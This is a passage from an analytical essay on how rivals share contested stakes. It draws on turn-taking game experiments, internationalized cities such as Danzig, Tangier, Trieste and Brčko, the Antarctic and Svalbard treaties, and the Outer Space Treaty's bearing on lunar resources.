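| Alone at the good spot | 98 | 120 |
| Alone at the bad spot | 42 | 20 |
| Both at the good spot | 49 each | 60 each |
| Both at the bad spot | 21 each | 10 each |
| Average from taking turns | 70 | 70 |

In a single round, the good spot is the better choice whatever the other player does, so two selfish players would both go there. If they expect to meet again, they can do better by alternating. Each round had a nine in ten chance of being followed by another. Each student played the whole game seven times, always with a new partner.

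Pairs often took turns in both versions, and more often under low conflict. A player who goes to the bad spot while the partner is at the good one gives up 7 points under low conflict (49 minus 42) but 40 under high conflict. In the most common pattern, one player took the bad spot in the first round and the other took it in the second. Students who had succeeded at this with one partner tended to teach the next by making the first sacrifice. Once both players had experience taking turns, the difference between the two versions disappeared.

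Learning to alternate took longer in a traffic game described by Helbing, Schönhof and colleagues in *How individuals learn to take turns*. In each of 24 pairs, two players chose between a freeway and a side road for 300 rounds. If both took the freeway, each scored 0. If only one did, that player gained 300 and the other lost 100, so alternating earned each an average of 100 a round. Most pairs eventually alternated, but one pair needed about 220 rounds to settle into it, and 7 of the 24 never achieved lasting cooperation.

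Players coordinate more easily when they can see what their partner is doing or share a signal. *The Coordination Gap* (2026) describes an experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which two players earned nothing if they chose the same prize, but if they chose different ones, one earned 3 points and the other 2. Turn-taking was much more common when the players could react to each other's movements, and some pairs alternated almost perfectly. Zhao (2021) found that a shared signal with no effect on the payoffs greatly helped players to alternate in continuous time. A handover date in a coalition agreement may help in the same way, since it tells both parties when to expect the change. Zhao also found that the player in the worse position started most of the switches.

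None of these players could use a turn at the good spot to keep it permanently, so p in the earlier calculation was zero. The experiments are therefore more relevant to the Irish parties, who had to agree on a schedule, than to Buyoya, who had an army. A closer test of Buyoya's situation would let the player at the good spot pay for a chance to hold it for the rest of the game, and vary the odds to see whether players start refusing to hand it over near 0.57.

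## Can an outside body hold a disputed city? Danzig, Tangier, Trieste and Brčko

Rivals who expect each other to refuse a handover may prefer that neither holds the stake. For a city, this means control by an international body or a group of states, an arrangement called an internationalized territory. Governments tried it in Danzig and Tangier between the world wars, planned it for Trieste and Jerusalem in 1947, and have kept a version of it in the Bosnian district of Brčko since the 1990s. The rivals can accept such a custodian because it has no claim to the city, but for the same reason it may not care enough to defend it.

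### Danzig, 1920–1939

Danzig, now Gdańsk, is a port near the mouth of the Vistula. After the First World War, about 350,000 people lived in the city and the land around it, about 95% of whom spoke German. Newly independent Poland claimed the city because Poland had no other good port and the victors had promised it access to the sea. Germany, which had ruled the city until then, wanted to keep it. Under the Treaty of Versailles, Danzig became a Free City in 1920, with the League of Nations as its protector.

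Danzigers elected a parliament, which chose a government called the Senate. Poland conducted the city's foreign relations, included it in the Polish customs area and ran most of its railways. A board with equal numbers of Danzigers and Poles and a neutral chairman managed the harbour. The League's High Commissioner lived in the city and ruled on disputes between Danzig and Poland, and either side could appeal to the League Council in Geneva.

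For some years this worked fairly well. In January 1925 Poland put up its own letterboxes in the streets, and people painted them overnight in the colours of the old German Empire. The High Commissioner ruled against Poland, but the international court in The Hague ruled in its favour, and the boxes stayed. By then Poland was already planning to do without Danzig. The city's dockers had refused to unload munitions for Poland during its war with Soviet Russia in 1920, so Poland built a rival port at Gdynia, a few miles up the coast. By the early 1930s Gdynia was handling more cargo than Danzig.

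The High Commissioner had no soldiers, and the city's police answered to the Senate. In May 1933 the Nazis won just over half the vote and took over the Senate. They harassed opponents and closed newspapers, although the League had guaranteed the city's constitution. Despite heavy intimidation, they won only 43 of the 72 seats in the 1935 election, five short of the two-thirds they needed to change the constitution lawfully.

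Seán Lester, the Irish High Commissioner, reported the breaches to Geneva, and the court in The Hague advised that some of the Senate's new criminal decrees were unconstitutional. The League Council could only ask the Senate to comply. Poland, which had signed a non-aggression declaration with Germany in 1934, cared more about its own rights in the port than about the rights of the opposition. Lester's successor largely stayed out of the city's politics, and by the end of 1937 the Nazis had eliminated the other German parties.

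On 1 September 1939 a German warship opened fire on the Polish military depot in Danzig's harbour. The local Nazi leader, Albert Forster, announced that the city had joined Germany and told the High Commissioner to leave. In 1945 Poland took Danzig and expelled most of the Germans who had not already fled.

### Tangier, 1923–1956

Tangier faces Spain across the Strait of Gibraltar. By 1912 France and Spain had divided Morocco into two protectorates, and each wanted the city. Britain mainly wanted to keep any strong power from fortifying the shore opposite its base at Gibraltar. In December 1923 the three countries agreed on a statute that made Tangier neutral and demilitarized.

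The sultan of Morocco stayed sovereign in name, and his representative governed the Moroccan residents. The powers controlled most other matters. An assembly of Europeans and Moroccans passed the laws, a committee of the powers' consuls could veto them, and a mixed court with European judges heard cases involving foreigners. A few hundred gendarmes kept order, and Spain stationed troops in the zone around the city.

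Spain sent those troops in on 14 June 1940, the day the Germans entered Paris. It said it was protecting Tangier's neutrality, but that November it abolished the international institutions and began to absorb the city into its own zone. France had just been defeated and Britain needed Spain to stay out of the war, so Britain protested but no country fought for the city.

In August 1945 Britain, France, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to restore the international regime in Tangier, and the Spanish troops left in October. Most of the residents were Moroccans, and in 1947 Sultan Mohammed V went there to call for a united Morocco. The restored regime lasted until Morocco became independent in 1956, and at a conference that October the powers agreed to give up their rights. It was easy to return the city partly because the sultan had never lost his title to it.

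### Trieste, 1947–1954

Italy and Yugoslavia both claimed Trieste, an Adriatic port with a mainly Italian population and mainly Slovene villages behind it. Yugoslav forces captured the city in May 1945 and left in June under British and American pressure. The 1947 peace treaty with Italy created a Free Territory of Trieste. The United Nations Security Council was to guarantee its independence and appoint a governor who was not a citizen of Italy, Yugoslavia or the territory.

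Until the governor arrived, British and American troops would run the city and its surroundings, called Zone A, and Yugoslav troops would run the coast to the south, called Zone B. Each of the three armies could keep 5,000 men there. The Council never appointed a governor, because its permanent members could not agree on one and soon had reasons not to try. In March 1948, a few weeks before an election that the Italian Communists might have won, Britain, France and the United States proposed to give the whole territory to Italy. Yugoslavia then broke with the Soviet Union, and the West began to seek its support as well as Italy's. When the Soviet Union proposed a Swiss officer as governor in 1949, the Western powers would not vote for him.

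In October 1953 Britain and the United States announced that they would hand Zone A to Italy. Yugoslavia's leader, Tito, said he would treat the entry of Italian troops as aggression, and Italy and Yugoslavia moved soldiers to the border. In November police in Trieste shot dead six people during pro-Italian riots. A year later the four governments agreed in London that Italy would administer Zone A and Yugoslavia Zone B, with a small change to the line between them. The agreement covered only administration, so the Italian and Yugoslav governments could each tell voters that they had not given up their claim to the other zone. Italy and Yugoslavia made the border final in the Treaty of Osimo in 1975.

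The Free Territory failed, since it never had the government that the treaty prescribed, but the attempt to settle the dispute over Trieste did much better. The two stopgap military zones kept the rival armies apart for seven years, while both governments got used to a line that neither would have accepted in 1947. The border also survived the breakup of Yugoslavia in 1991, when Zone B passed to Slovenia and Croatia. Both were far weaker than Italy, but Italy did not try to take the zone back.

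The victims of that success included the six people who died in 1953 and most of the Italians in Zone B, who left their homes. An international regime can therefore be useful as a temporary step before partition, but the people on the wrong side of the line may suffer for it.

### The plan for Jerusalem

The UN General Assembly proposed a similar regime for Jerusalem and Bethlehem in November 1947, as part of its plan to divide Palestine into a Jewish and an Arab state. A UN governor from neither state would run the area with a police force recruited abroad. After ten years the residents could vote on changes.

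Jewish leaders accepted the plan and Arab leaders rejected it, but the war of 1948 left Israel holding the west of the city and Jordan the east, including the Old City. Neither would give up its half, and Samuels cites their opposition as the reason nobody could apply the statute. When the General Assembly repeated its demand in December 1949, Israel moved its parliament to Jerusalem. Jordan annexed its part the next April, and the UN had no army to send against either country.

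### Brčko: a district inside both halves of Bosnia

Brčko is a river port in northern Bosnia. The Dayton agreement, which ended the Bosnian war in 1995, left the country as one state with two self-governing "entities": the mostly Bosniak (Bosnian Muslim) and Croat Federation, and the Serb-led Republika Srpska. Brčko was the one territorial question the negotiators could not settle, and according to Samuels it nearly wrecked the talks. They left the town in temporary Serb custody and referred its future to three arbitrators.

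The Brčko Arbitral Tribunal's *Final Award* (1999) sets out both claims. The Federation argued that most of the area's people had been Bosniaks and Croats before the war, that it needed the route north to Europe, and that Serbs should not keep the town after driving everyone else out. Republika Srpska replied that its western and eastern halves met only at Brčko, and that Dayton had promised it 49% of Bosnia.

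Temporary custody gave the Serb authorities time to make their hold permanent. About 26,000 displaced Serbs had moved to Brčko, mostly into homes that belonged to expelled Bosniaks and Croats, and local officials urged them to stay. One Serb official said only nine of them had gone back to the Federation in two years. A Bosniak shopkeeper who returned with his family in 1998 had his shop and car bombed, and the police arrested nobody.

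The tribunal had put an international Supervisor in charge in 1997. In March 1998 it warned Republika Srpska that its position in Brčko would weaken unless it showed real progress on shared government and the return of displaced people. Around that time the International Crisis Group, a research organisation, urged the parties to agree on a settlement for the whole pre-war municipality that would avoid creating winners and losers. Neither the parties nor the arbitrators reached agreement, so the presiding arbitrator, the American lawyer Roberts Owen, decided alone, as the rules allowed. The two arbitrators the parties had appointed did not sign.

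In March 1999 Owen decided to make the whole pre-war municipality part of both entities at once and let neither govern it. The district would have its own elected assembly, courts and police, under the sovereignty of Bosnia as a whole. This overlap solved a legal problem, because Bosnia's constitution allows exactly two entities and a district outside both would have looked like a third. It also answered the demand for 49%. Because all of Brčko now counted as part of each entity, Republika Srpska's share of Bosnia and the Federation's share both went up.

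The tribunal also let people pass through the district without giving either entity control of it. Civilians could cross freely, but both entities had to withdraw their troops, and Serb forces would need permission from the NATO-led peacekeepers to pass through. Residents could choose to be citizens of either entity, wherever in the district they lived, and owed neither entity taxes or military service. The Supervisor could use an ethnic formula to reserve offices, so that no group would gain control just by moving more of its people in.

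An entity that seriously obstructed the plan could lose the district to the other. Suppose that sharing Brčko is worth 50 to an entity, controlling it alone is worth 100, and an attempt to seize it has a 20% chance of success. If failure only meant a return to sharing, an attempt would be worth 60 on average, so the entity would have reason to keep trying. If failure means losing everything, an attempt is worth only 20, less than sharing. The United States repeated the threat in public on the day of the award, according to Peace Accords Matrix's *International Arbitration*.

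Such a penalty is much less useful against small breaches. Nobody is likely to take a whole district from an entity for opening an office there, so an entity could extend its influence one step at a time, as Ben-Gvir did on the Temple Mount. The Supervisor can impose lighter penalties, but the governments that oversee the Dayton settlement suspended the Supervisor's functions in 2012 without abolishing the post.

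The district began operating in 2000, and fighting has not resumed there. In the 2013 census, about 42% of its 83,000 people were Bosniaks, 35% Serbs and 21% Croats. As before the war, no group had a majority, but the Serb share was higher than in 1991.

In 2026 Brčko was doing better than the rest of Bosnia and Herzegovina. OHR's *69th Report of the High Representative for Implementation of the Peace Agreement* (2026), from the international office that oversees the civilian side of the Dayton peace agreement, describes a generally positive trend in the district. But it also reports that Republika Srpska was trying to extend its activities there, contrary to the arbitration award.

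Some Bosnian critics are more alarmed. At a meeting in Sarajevo that June, Enes Pašalić, from an association of Brčko intellectuals, warned that the district could end up divided between the entities, according to Federalna's *Krug 99* (2026). His complaint that residents now hold entity citizenship is weak, since the 1999 award offered them that choice. His fear of division is more reasonable. Owen wrote that he might have given the Serb-held part of Brčko to the Federation if Milorad Dodik, then a moderate, had not become Republika Srpska's prime minister in 1998. Dodik lost the entity's presidency in 2025 after a criminal conviction, but he still leads its ruling party and now talks openly of union with Serbia.

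The supervisors are also divided. According to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), China and Russia want the High Representative's office closed, while Western governments insist that a list of conditions be met first. Sladojević (2026) reports in *Vijeće naroda RS danas odlučuje o Deklaraciji o zatvaranju OHR-a* that Republika Srpska's assembly adopted its own declaration calling for the office's closure in late May.

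The High Representative, Christian Schmidt, left that summer, and the governments responsible could not agree on a successor. Federalna's *Počelo dvodnevno zasjedanje Upravnog odbora PIC-a* (2026) reports that they put the American diplomat Louis Crishock, already Brčko's Supervisor, in temporary charge from 1 July. On 2 December he said that consultations on a permanent appointment were continuing, according to Federalna's *Crishock nakon sjednice PIC-a* (2026). Trieste's international regime never got past disagreement over an appointment, but Brčko has had its own government since 2000 and an elected assembly since 2004, and it can manage most of its business without a High Representative.

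### Lack of force, or residents who wanted to leave?

Two common explanations for why international cities fail are that the outside body has no force of its own and that the residents would rather belong to a neighbour.

| Territory | Force at hand | What residents wanted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danzig | None under the League; police under the Senate | Mostly Germany | Nazi takeover from within, then annexation |
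| Tangier, 1940 | A few hundred gendarmes | Few wanted Spain | Spanish seizure |
| Tangier, 1956 | A small police force | Mostly Morocco | Agreed return |
| Trieste | British, American and Yugoslav troops | Mostly Italy in the city; many Slovenes wanted Yugoslavia | Partition |
| Jerusalem plan | Israeli and Jordanian armies; none under the UN | Divided | Never began |
| Brčko | NATO-led, later European Union, troops | Divided between the entities | Still in force |

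Danzig fits both explanations, so it cannot show which matters more. Weakness clearly explains what happened in Tangier in 1940, because Spain took the city without any popular movement in its favour. Trieste supports the other explanation, because thousands of British and American soldiers could keep order there but could not make Italians want to be citizens of a Free Territory.

The Saar, a German coal region that the League governed from 1920, helps separate the two. Its people voted on their future in January 1935, when the Nazis were already in power in Germany. The League sent about 3,300 British, Italian, Swedish and Dutch soldiers, who kept order during the vote. But around 90% of voters chose Germany, and the League handed the region over peacefully, ending international rule.

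It seems, then, that force mainly affects whether an international regime ends in violence, while the residents' wishes affect where the territory goes. A similar contingent might have protected Danzig's opposition parties that same year, but it could not have stopped the German army in 1939, and even many of the Nazis' opponents in the city wanted to rejoin Germany.

Brčko's residents also had loyalties outside the district, but they were divided, and no single group could vote the district into either entity. Residents could also become citizens of the entity they preferred without any change to the border. Jerusalem's population was divided too, with roughly equal numbers of Jews and Arabs in the area that the UN meant to govern. That division was not enough to make international rule work there, because armies had taken the city before any international government existed.

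The force also does not have to be in the city. Tangier had no garrison when Spain occupied it in 1940, and the Spanish left in 1945 without a foreign army driving them out. By then the powers that wanted the city back had won the war, and Franco, whose regime had leaned towards the losing side, could not risk refusing them.

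## Can claims be frozen, or ownership separated from use? Antarctica and Svalbard

Antarctica has no custodian and no agreed owner. Seven states claim parts of the continent, and most other governments recognise none of the claims. In 1959 the seven claimants and five other states agreed to leave the question of ownership open for as long as their treaty lasts. Norway is the undisputed owner of Svalbard, a group of islands between mainland Norway and the North Pole, but a 1920 treaty lets citizens of more than forty other states fish, mine and trade there on the same terms as Norwegians.

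### Three claims to one peninsula

Britain, Argentina and Chile each claim a wedge of Antarctica that narrows towards the South Pole.

| Claimant | Sector | Claimed since |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 20° to 80° west | 1908 |
| Argentina | 25° to 74° west | 1940s |
| Chile | 53° to 90° west | 1940 |

Britain, Argentina and Chile all claim the land between 53° and 74° west, which includes most of the Antarctic Peninsula. In the 1940s and 1950s they each put up huts, flags and post offices there and sometimes removed one another's. In February 1952 Argentines at Hope Bay fired a machine gun over the heads of a British landing party. A year later a British force pulled down Argentine and Chilean huts on Deception Island and arrested two Argentines. Britain applied to the International Court of Justice in 1955, but Argentina and Chile would not accept its jurisdiction.

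Article IV of the United Nations Treaty Series' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959) dealt with the claims in four steps.

- A state that had already claimed territory did not give up its claim by signing.
- A state with grounds for a claim it had not yet made kept those grounds. This suited the United States and the Soviet Union. Both the United States and Russia still maintain such a "basis of claim", according to Arctic Portal's *International Agreements*.
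- Signing did not commit any state to recognising another's claim, or to rejecting it.
- Nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can be a basis for "asserting, supporting or denying a claim". No state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one in that time.

The first three steps let every government keep the legal position it held in 1959, and the fourth prevents any of them from strengthening that position. A British station on the peninsula stands on British soil according to Britain, on Argentine soil according to Argentina, and on no country's soil according to the United States. The station can operate without any of them giving up its position. The Outer Space Treaty, however, rules out national claims.

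The fourth step removes the incentive to do things just to strengthen a claim, which is the incentive that makes monks in Jerusalem fight over who sweeps a stair. Suppose a station costs 10 to run and its research is worth 7. If the station also makes the government five percentage points more likely to end up with land worth 100, that adds 5 to its value, and it is worth building. Rivals then have a reason to obstruct it or build their own next door. Under Article IV the extra 5 should disappear, so the government saves its money and rivals can ignore any station it does build.

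Governments have not always acted as if their claims had disappeared. Argentina flew a pregnant woman to its Esperanza base, where in January 1978 she gave birth to the first person known to have been born on the continent. Chile later opened a village with a school on King George Island. Neither act can strengthen a claim under the treaty. But if the treaty ever ended, a state with people living there would find it easier to hold the land, regardless of legal arguments about how they came to be there.

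The treaty doesn't fully settle some questions that normally depend on who owns the territory, such as which country tries a criminal. Inspectors and exchange scientists can be tried only by their own country's courts. For everyone else, the governments concerned must "immediately consult together". In October 2018 a Russian engineer stabbed a colleague at Bellingshausen, a Russian station on an island that Argentina, Chile and Britain all claim. Russia took him home to prosecute him, and none of the three claimants tried to put him on trial.

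### Open bases and a veto for every voting state

The treaty bans military bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests in Antarctica, though soldiers may support research. It also bans nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste. Each state with a vote may send inspectors to any station at any time and watch from the air. American inspectors visited Soviet stations in 1964, when the two countries could not agree on inspecting each other's nuclear forces.

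These rules address both of Fearon's main causes of war. Inspection reduces hidden information by letting rivals check for themselves. The ban on bases eases the commitment problem because holding ground then does little to strengthen a state for a later fight. The limit on fortresses did the same in Andorra.

The states with a vote meet regularly, and a measure takes effect only when every state entitled to take part has approved it. The original twelve have a permanent vote. A state that joins later has a vote only while it does "substantial scientific research" in Antarctica, such as by running a station. Running a station can therefore give a country a veto, although it can't give it land. China joined the treaty in 1983, opened its first station in February 1985 and gained a vote that October. It opened its fifth station in 2024.

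### What can reopen in 2048

The 1959 treaty did not mention minerals. In 1988 the parties finished negotiating an agreement that would have permitted mining under strict controls. Australia and France then decided not to bring it into force and pushed for a ban, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*. The result was the 1991 Madrid Protocol, which prohibits all mineral activity except scientific research.

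The ban on mining in Antarctica has no time limit. The Australian Antarctic Program's *The Madrid Protocol* calls the "50-year ban", which many people believe expires in 2048, a common misconception. The voting states can change the Protocol at any time if they all agree. From 2048, 50 years after the Protocol came into force, any one of them can call a review conference, which can adopt changes without unanimity.

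The later stages are much harder. The Biodiversity Center of Japan's *The Antarctic Treaty* reproduces the voting rule in Article 25 of the Protocol. A majority of all the parties must support a change, including three quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991, which means at least 20 of them. For the change to take effect, three quarters of the current voting states must ratify it, including all 26, so each of the 26 keeps a veto after 2048. Capacity4dev's *Protocol On Environment Protection To The Antarctic Treaty (Madrid, 1991)* adds that the ban must stay until a binding legal regime for mining is in force.

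A party can get around the veto only by leaving the Protocol. It may give two years' notice if a conference has adopted a change that has not taken effect within three years. Calling a conference and losing the vote does not give it this right. If a conference adopted a change in 2048, a party could leave as early as 2053.

The state would not gain any land by leaving the Protocol either. It would still be a party to the Antarctic Treaty, so it could not claim the ground under its mine, and no government could grant a licence that all the others would recognise. Investors might hesitate to spend billions on those terms. Freezing the claims probably discouraged mining even before the parties banned it.

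The original treaty also has a withdrawal procedure. Since 1991 any voting state has been able to call a conference to review the treaty, though none has done so. If states deadlocked over an amendment adopted at such a conference, dissatisfied states could withdraw.

### Krill and the cost of consensus

Krill, small shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat, are now the region's most contested resource. Companies sell them as fish feed and health supplements. *The governance of Antarctic krill* (2026) describes growing commercial interest in krill products and in the animals' genetic material. A separate body, the Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), sets the fishing rules, also by consensus.

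In 2009 the commission promised to create a network of marine reserves. It has created two, the later in the Ross Sea in 2016. *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026) reports that the commission's meeting in Hobart ended on 30 October 2026 without new reserves or revised krill rules. *Antarctic krill fishery closes early for second consecutive year* (Eco News, 2026) reports that the fishery had closed ahead of schedule that August. The early closure suggests that the catch limit still works, but the limit does little to stop ships from concentrating where penguins feed, which reserves would prevent.

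Walters (2026) reports in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China and Russia have blocked most of the proposed reserves for about 15 years. Walters also describes a plan attributed to China for its own reserve in the Cosmonauts Sea, under a model of protection that China wants to write into the commission's rules. Russia has surveyed the rock beneath Antarctic seas. It calls the work science, which the Protocol allows, but critics suspect it of looking for oil. Inspectors can't easily tell which it is, because the same instruments serve both purposes.

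Argentina and Chile are jointly promoting a reserve off the Antarctic Peninsula, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). Both claim the nearby coast, but under Article IV neither weakens its claim by working with the other.

Campaigners for the reserves rely on the same veto to protect the mining ban. The Antarctic and Southern Ocean Coalition argues in *The Antarctic Treaty* that major changes to the Protocol are unlikely because the parties find consensus so difficult. Consensus protects existing rules. This works well for the mining ban, which the parties adopted before anyone had a mine there to protect, but badly for krill, which ships were catching long before the parties discussed reserves.

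### Svalbard: one owner and many users

Before 1920 nobody owned Svalbard. Whalers and hunters from several countries had quarrelled there since the seventeenth century, and by 1900 companies were digging coal with no government to register their claims. The Supreme Court of Norway's *HR-2023-491-P* (2023) recounts how Norway called three conferences before the First World War and proposed that the islands stay unowned under an international administration led by Norway, Sweden and Russia. The governments could not agree, and Norway later called the difficulties "practically insurmountable".

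At the Paris peace talks in 1919, a commission considered making Norway the caretaker of Svalbard under the League of Nations. It chose full sovereignty with guarantees for everyone else, because that would settle the matter for good. In *The Svalbard Treaty and Norwegian Sovereignty*, Jensen (2020) describes the result as fulfilling a long-standing Norwegian ambition. According to its chief negotiator, the United States joined the talks only to protect its mining companies, so equal access gave it what it wanted without any territory.

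*The Svalbard Treaty* (1920) recognises Norway's "full and absolute sovereignty" and then limits how Norway may use it.

- Nationals of all the parties may fish and hunt on equal terms, on land and in the territorial waters.
- They may enter for any reason and carry on shipping, industry, mining and trade, as long as they obey local law.
- They have equal rights to own property and minerals, and Norway must pay compensation for anything it expropriates.
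- Norway must spend any taxes it raises there on the islands themselves, and may collect no more than they need. It may charge at most 1% on exported minerals.
- Norway may not build or allow naval bases or fortifications, and nobody may use the islands for "warlike purposes".

The equal treatment rule lets Norway restrict activity as long as the restrictions also apply to Norwegians, so it may close a valley to protect reindeer if it closes it to everyone. The treaty gives the other parties no regular meeting, veto or right of inspection. Because Norway makes the decisions, the islands avoid the deadlock that holds up Antarctic reserves, but the other parties have to trust Norway to apply the limits on its own power.

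### Does equality stop at twelve miles?

In 1920 states controlled only a narrow strip of sea along their coasts, and anyone could fish beyond it. International law has since given coastal states exclusive rights to seabed resources, usually out to 200 nautical miles or more. The treaty guarantees equality in Svalbard's "territorial waters", which now reach 12 miles. Norway says its duty stops there, while several other parties say it extends to the seabed beyond.

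A dispute over snow crabs brought the question to court. The crabs live on the seabed, so they legally count as a seabed resource, like oil. In 2017 the Norwegian coast guard stopped the *Senator*, a Latvian ship that was catching them off Svalbard under a European Union licence that Norway did not accept. The ship's owner, SIA North Star, applied for Norwegian permits for three ships. Norway refused because it gives these permits only to Norwegian vessels.

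North Star argued that Norway has rights to this seabed only because it owns Svalbard, so the conditions on that ownership should apply to the seabed too. Otherwise, it said, Norway would be freer to exclude foreigners 50 miles from the coast than 5 miles from it. It added that no other party shared Norway's view.

All fifteen judges ruled for Norway in March 2023. They held that the treaty's drafters understood "territorial waters" to mean a coastal strip. They reasoned that the drafters could have demanded equality in all future resources but instead listed particular rights in particular places. The judges agreed that Norway's rights grow stronger further from shore, but attributed this to later changes in the law of the sea.

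The judges' textual argument is strong, because in 1920 nobody needed a treaty right to fish in the open sea. Their argument about the treaty's purpose is weaker. They conceded that the aim of an "equitable regime" could favour the company, but suggested that leaving the resources to one country might be better for stability, since equal rights for every party could lead to more conflict. The same could have been said of coal in 1920, yet the powers chose equal rights.

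Most of the money at stake is in oil and minerals, which the ruling also covers, according to *Norway Supreme Court Ruling on Snow Crab Case Impacts Oil* (Fouche, 2023). Norway normally takes 78% of oil companies' profits in tax. If the treaty's tax limits also applied to the seabed, Norway could collect only what the islands need, and fewer than 3,000 people live there.

The ruling binds Norwegian officials but not other governments. Legal scholar Øystein Jensen told Reuters that other states may not accept it and that an international court could still take up the question (Fouche, *In case affecting oil, Norway supreme court says EU ships cannot fish*).

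### Norway and Russia on Svalbard in 2026

Russia has mined coal at Barentsburg since Soviet times. On 2 September 2026 Norwegian authorities arrested a Russian state-owned ship there, the *Professor Molchanov*. The Ukrainian energy company Naftogaz was trying to collect 4.2 billion dollars that a tribunal in The Hague had ordered Russia to pay it. The Russian mining company Arktikugol said the arrest might breach the right to operate "without impediment". In *Russian Ship Arrested on Svalbard* (Bye, 2026), Jensen answers that the treaty gives Russians equal treatment, "not immunity from Norwegian law enforcement". This is the better reading, because the same treaty article requires everyone to obey local law.

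The number of Russians on Svalbard is growing as Norway's mining ends. *Putin Orders Development of Russian Settlements on NATO Territory* (Percival, 2026) reports that the two Russian settlements grew from 297 people in January 2025 to 419 in July 2026. The population of the two main Norwegian-run settlements fell slightly, from 2,556 to 2,504. Norway dug its last coal in June 2025. In November 2026 President Putin approved an Arctic strategy that calls for developing the Russian settlements and drops an earlier reference to cooperating with Norway there.

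Norway has been tightening its control over Svalbard for several years. In 2022 it took the local vote away from foreign residents who had not lived on the Norwegian mainland for at least three years. In 2024 it stopped the owners of a large private estate from selling without its consent, partly for fear of a Chinese buyer. The governor of Svalbard told a newspaper that officials had never had a greater presence in the Russian settlements. None of this clearly breaches the treaty, which does not cover voting, but it makes the islands feel less international to the foreigners who live there.

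Norway's defence minister said in December that Norway saw no Russian activity threatening its sovereignty, according to Teige (2026), in *Sandvik Says Norway Has Plans to Defend Svalbard*. Dwayne Ryan Menezes, who runs a polar research group, told Percival that he expects small tests to slowly erode Norwegian authority, and no military seizure. Mosebach (2026), in *Svalbard er norsk, men ikke som resten av Norge*, warns instead that Norway may use up goodwill it spent a century building if it looks for the outer legal limit of military activity on the islands.

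### Did the treaties cause the peace?

Antarctica may have stayed peaceful because there is little there worth taking. Britain made its claim in 1908 largely to license and tax whalers, who needed sheltered harbours. By the 1930s factory ships could process whales on the open sea, so the land had lost much of its commercial value well before 1959.

However, the treaty explains why the confrontations stopped better than low value does, since the peninsula was no more profitable in 1952, when Argentines fired over British heads, than in the 1960s. Still, the earlier confrontations had killed nobody, and the claimants had already begun to cooperate on science.

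The Falklands War of 1982 is the best test of whether Antarctica has stayed peaceful only because its land is poor. Argentina and Britain fought over the Falkland Islands and South Georgia, which also had few known resources, and about 900 people died. At the end of the war Britain removed an Argentine garrison from Southern Thule, about 60 kilometres north of the treaty area, but neither side attacked the other's stations inside it. That June both governments sent diplomats to Wellington to discuss Antarctic minerals. The comparison is imperfect because the Falklands had inhabitants to defend and Antarctica did not, but the war shows that poor land alone does not keep these two states from fighting.

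The mining ban has had no comparable test. If ore worth 100 costs 150 to extract, nobody will mine it, with or without a ban. If the cost falls to 60, a mine earns 40, and the ban holds only if the offender would lose more than 40 by breaking it. Compliance since 1998 shows only that states will keep a promise not to do something unprofitable. Krill fishing is profitable, and the parties have so far blocked one another's proposals on it without using force.

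Svalbard's coal was valuable enough for governments to bargain over, so low value cannot explain the treaty's early success. But the treaty did not keep the islands out of the Second World War. They lay near the convoy route to Russia and supplied weather reports that both sides wanted. Allied troops evacuated the miners in 1941, and in 1943 German battleships shelled the settlements, although Germany was a party to the treaty.

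In November 1944 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, demanded that Norway scrap the treaty, hand over Bear Island and share the rest of Svalbard as a condominium. Norway's parliament refused in 1947, and the Soviet Union did not try to impose its demands, even though Soviet citizens outnumbered Norwegians on the islands for much of the Cold War. Norway's membership of NATO from 1949 helps explain this restraint, since taking the islands would have risked a war with the alliance. The treaty also helps explain it. The Soviet Union could already mine coal and keep a foothold beside its northern fleet's sea route without owning the islands, so it would have gained little by taking them.

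That reasoning is weaker for the seabed, where Norway now claims the resources for itself. If companies find oil worth extracting there, the other parties will have much more to gain by challenging Norway than they did over crabs.

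## Can everyone agree that nobody owns it? Outer space and the dispute over its resources

In the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, governments agreed that no state could ever claim the Moon. No state had a claim to it at the time, whereas the states that froze their claims in Antarctica had already made them. The treaty now has 118 parties, according to the encyclopedia article *Outer Space Treaty*, including every country that launches its own astronauts. No government has claimed any part of the Moon since, but governments disagree about whether a company may own the ice it digs up there. Ice near the lunar south pole is one of the main targets of the next expeditions because crews could drink the water or split it into oxygen and rocket fuel.

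### Why both superpowers gave up the Moon

Articles I, II, VI and IX of the treaty matter most for ownership. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, publishes the text of the first two, and China's delegation summarised the other two in a 2024 submission to the United Nations.

- Article I lets every state explore and use space, with "free access to all areas of celestial bodies".
- Article II rules out national appropriation of space, including the Moon, by a claim of sovereignty, "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means".
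- Article VI makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. A government has to authorise a private mission and keep supervising it.
- Article IX tells states to act with due regard for one another's interests. They must also consult before doing anything that might harmfully interfere with another state's activities.

The Outer Space Treaty came out of arms control. In October 1963 the UN General Assembly had unanimously called on states to keep weapons of mass destruction out of space. In June 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft treaty, and both drafts contained the ban on appropriation. By then both countries had landed probes on the Moon but neither had landed a person, so neither knew who would be able to claim it.

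That uncertainty made the ban easier to accept. Suppose that owning the Moon is worth 100 to each side and free use of it is worth 40. If each side has an even chance of arriving first, a race for ownership is worth 50 to each. Both prefer free use if guarding a claim and risking a war over it would reduce that value by more than 10 on average. A state that had already landed would be much harder to persuade, because it could have the full 100 and would accept free use only if holding the Moon reduced that value by more than 60.

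The United States kept the bargain after winning the race to the Moon. When Congress required Apollo crews to plant only the American flag, it added that the flag was not a claim of sovereignty. But the country gave up very little by keeping its promise, since nobody in 1969 could have made money from owning the Moon.

### Is lunar ice like a fish?

The United States and its partners read Article II as covering land but not what people remove from it. They usually compare space to the high seas, where no state owns the water but a crew owns the fish it catches. They can also point to the right to use the Moon in Article I, which would mean little if a crew could not melt ice to drink. Past practice also supports their reading. The American and Soviet governments both kept the rocks and soil they brought back, and in 1993 an auction house in New York sold a few grains from the Soviet samples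 for $442,500.

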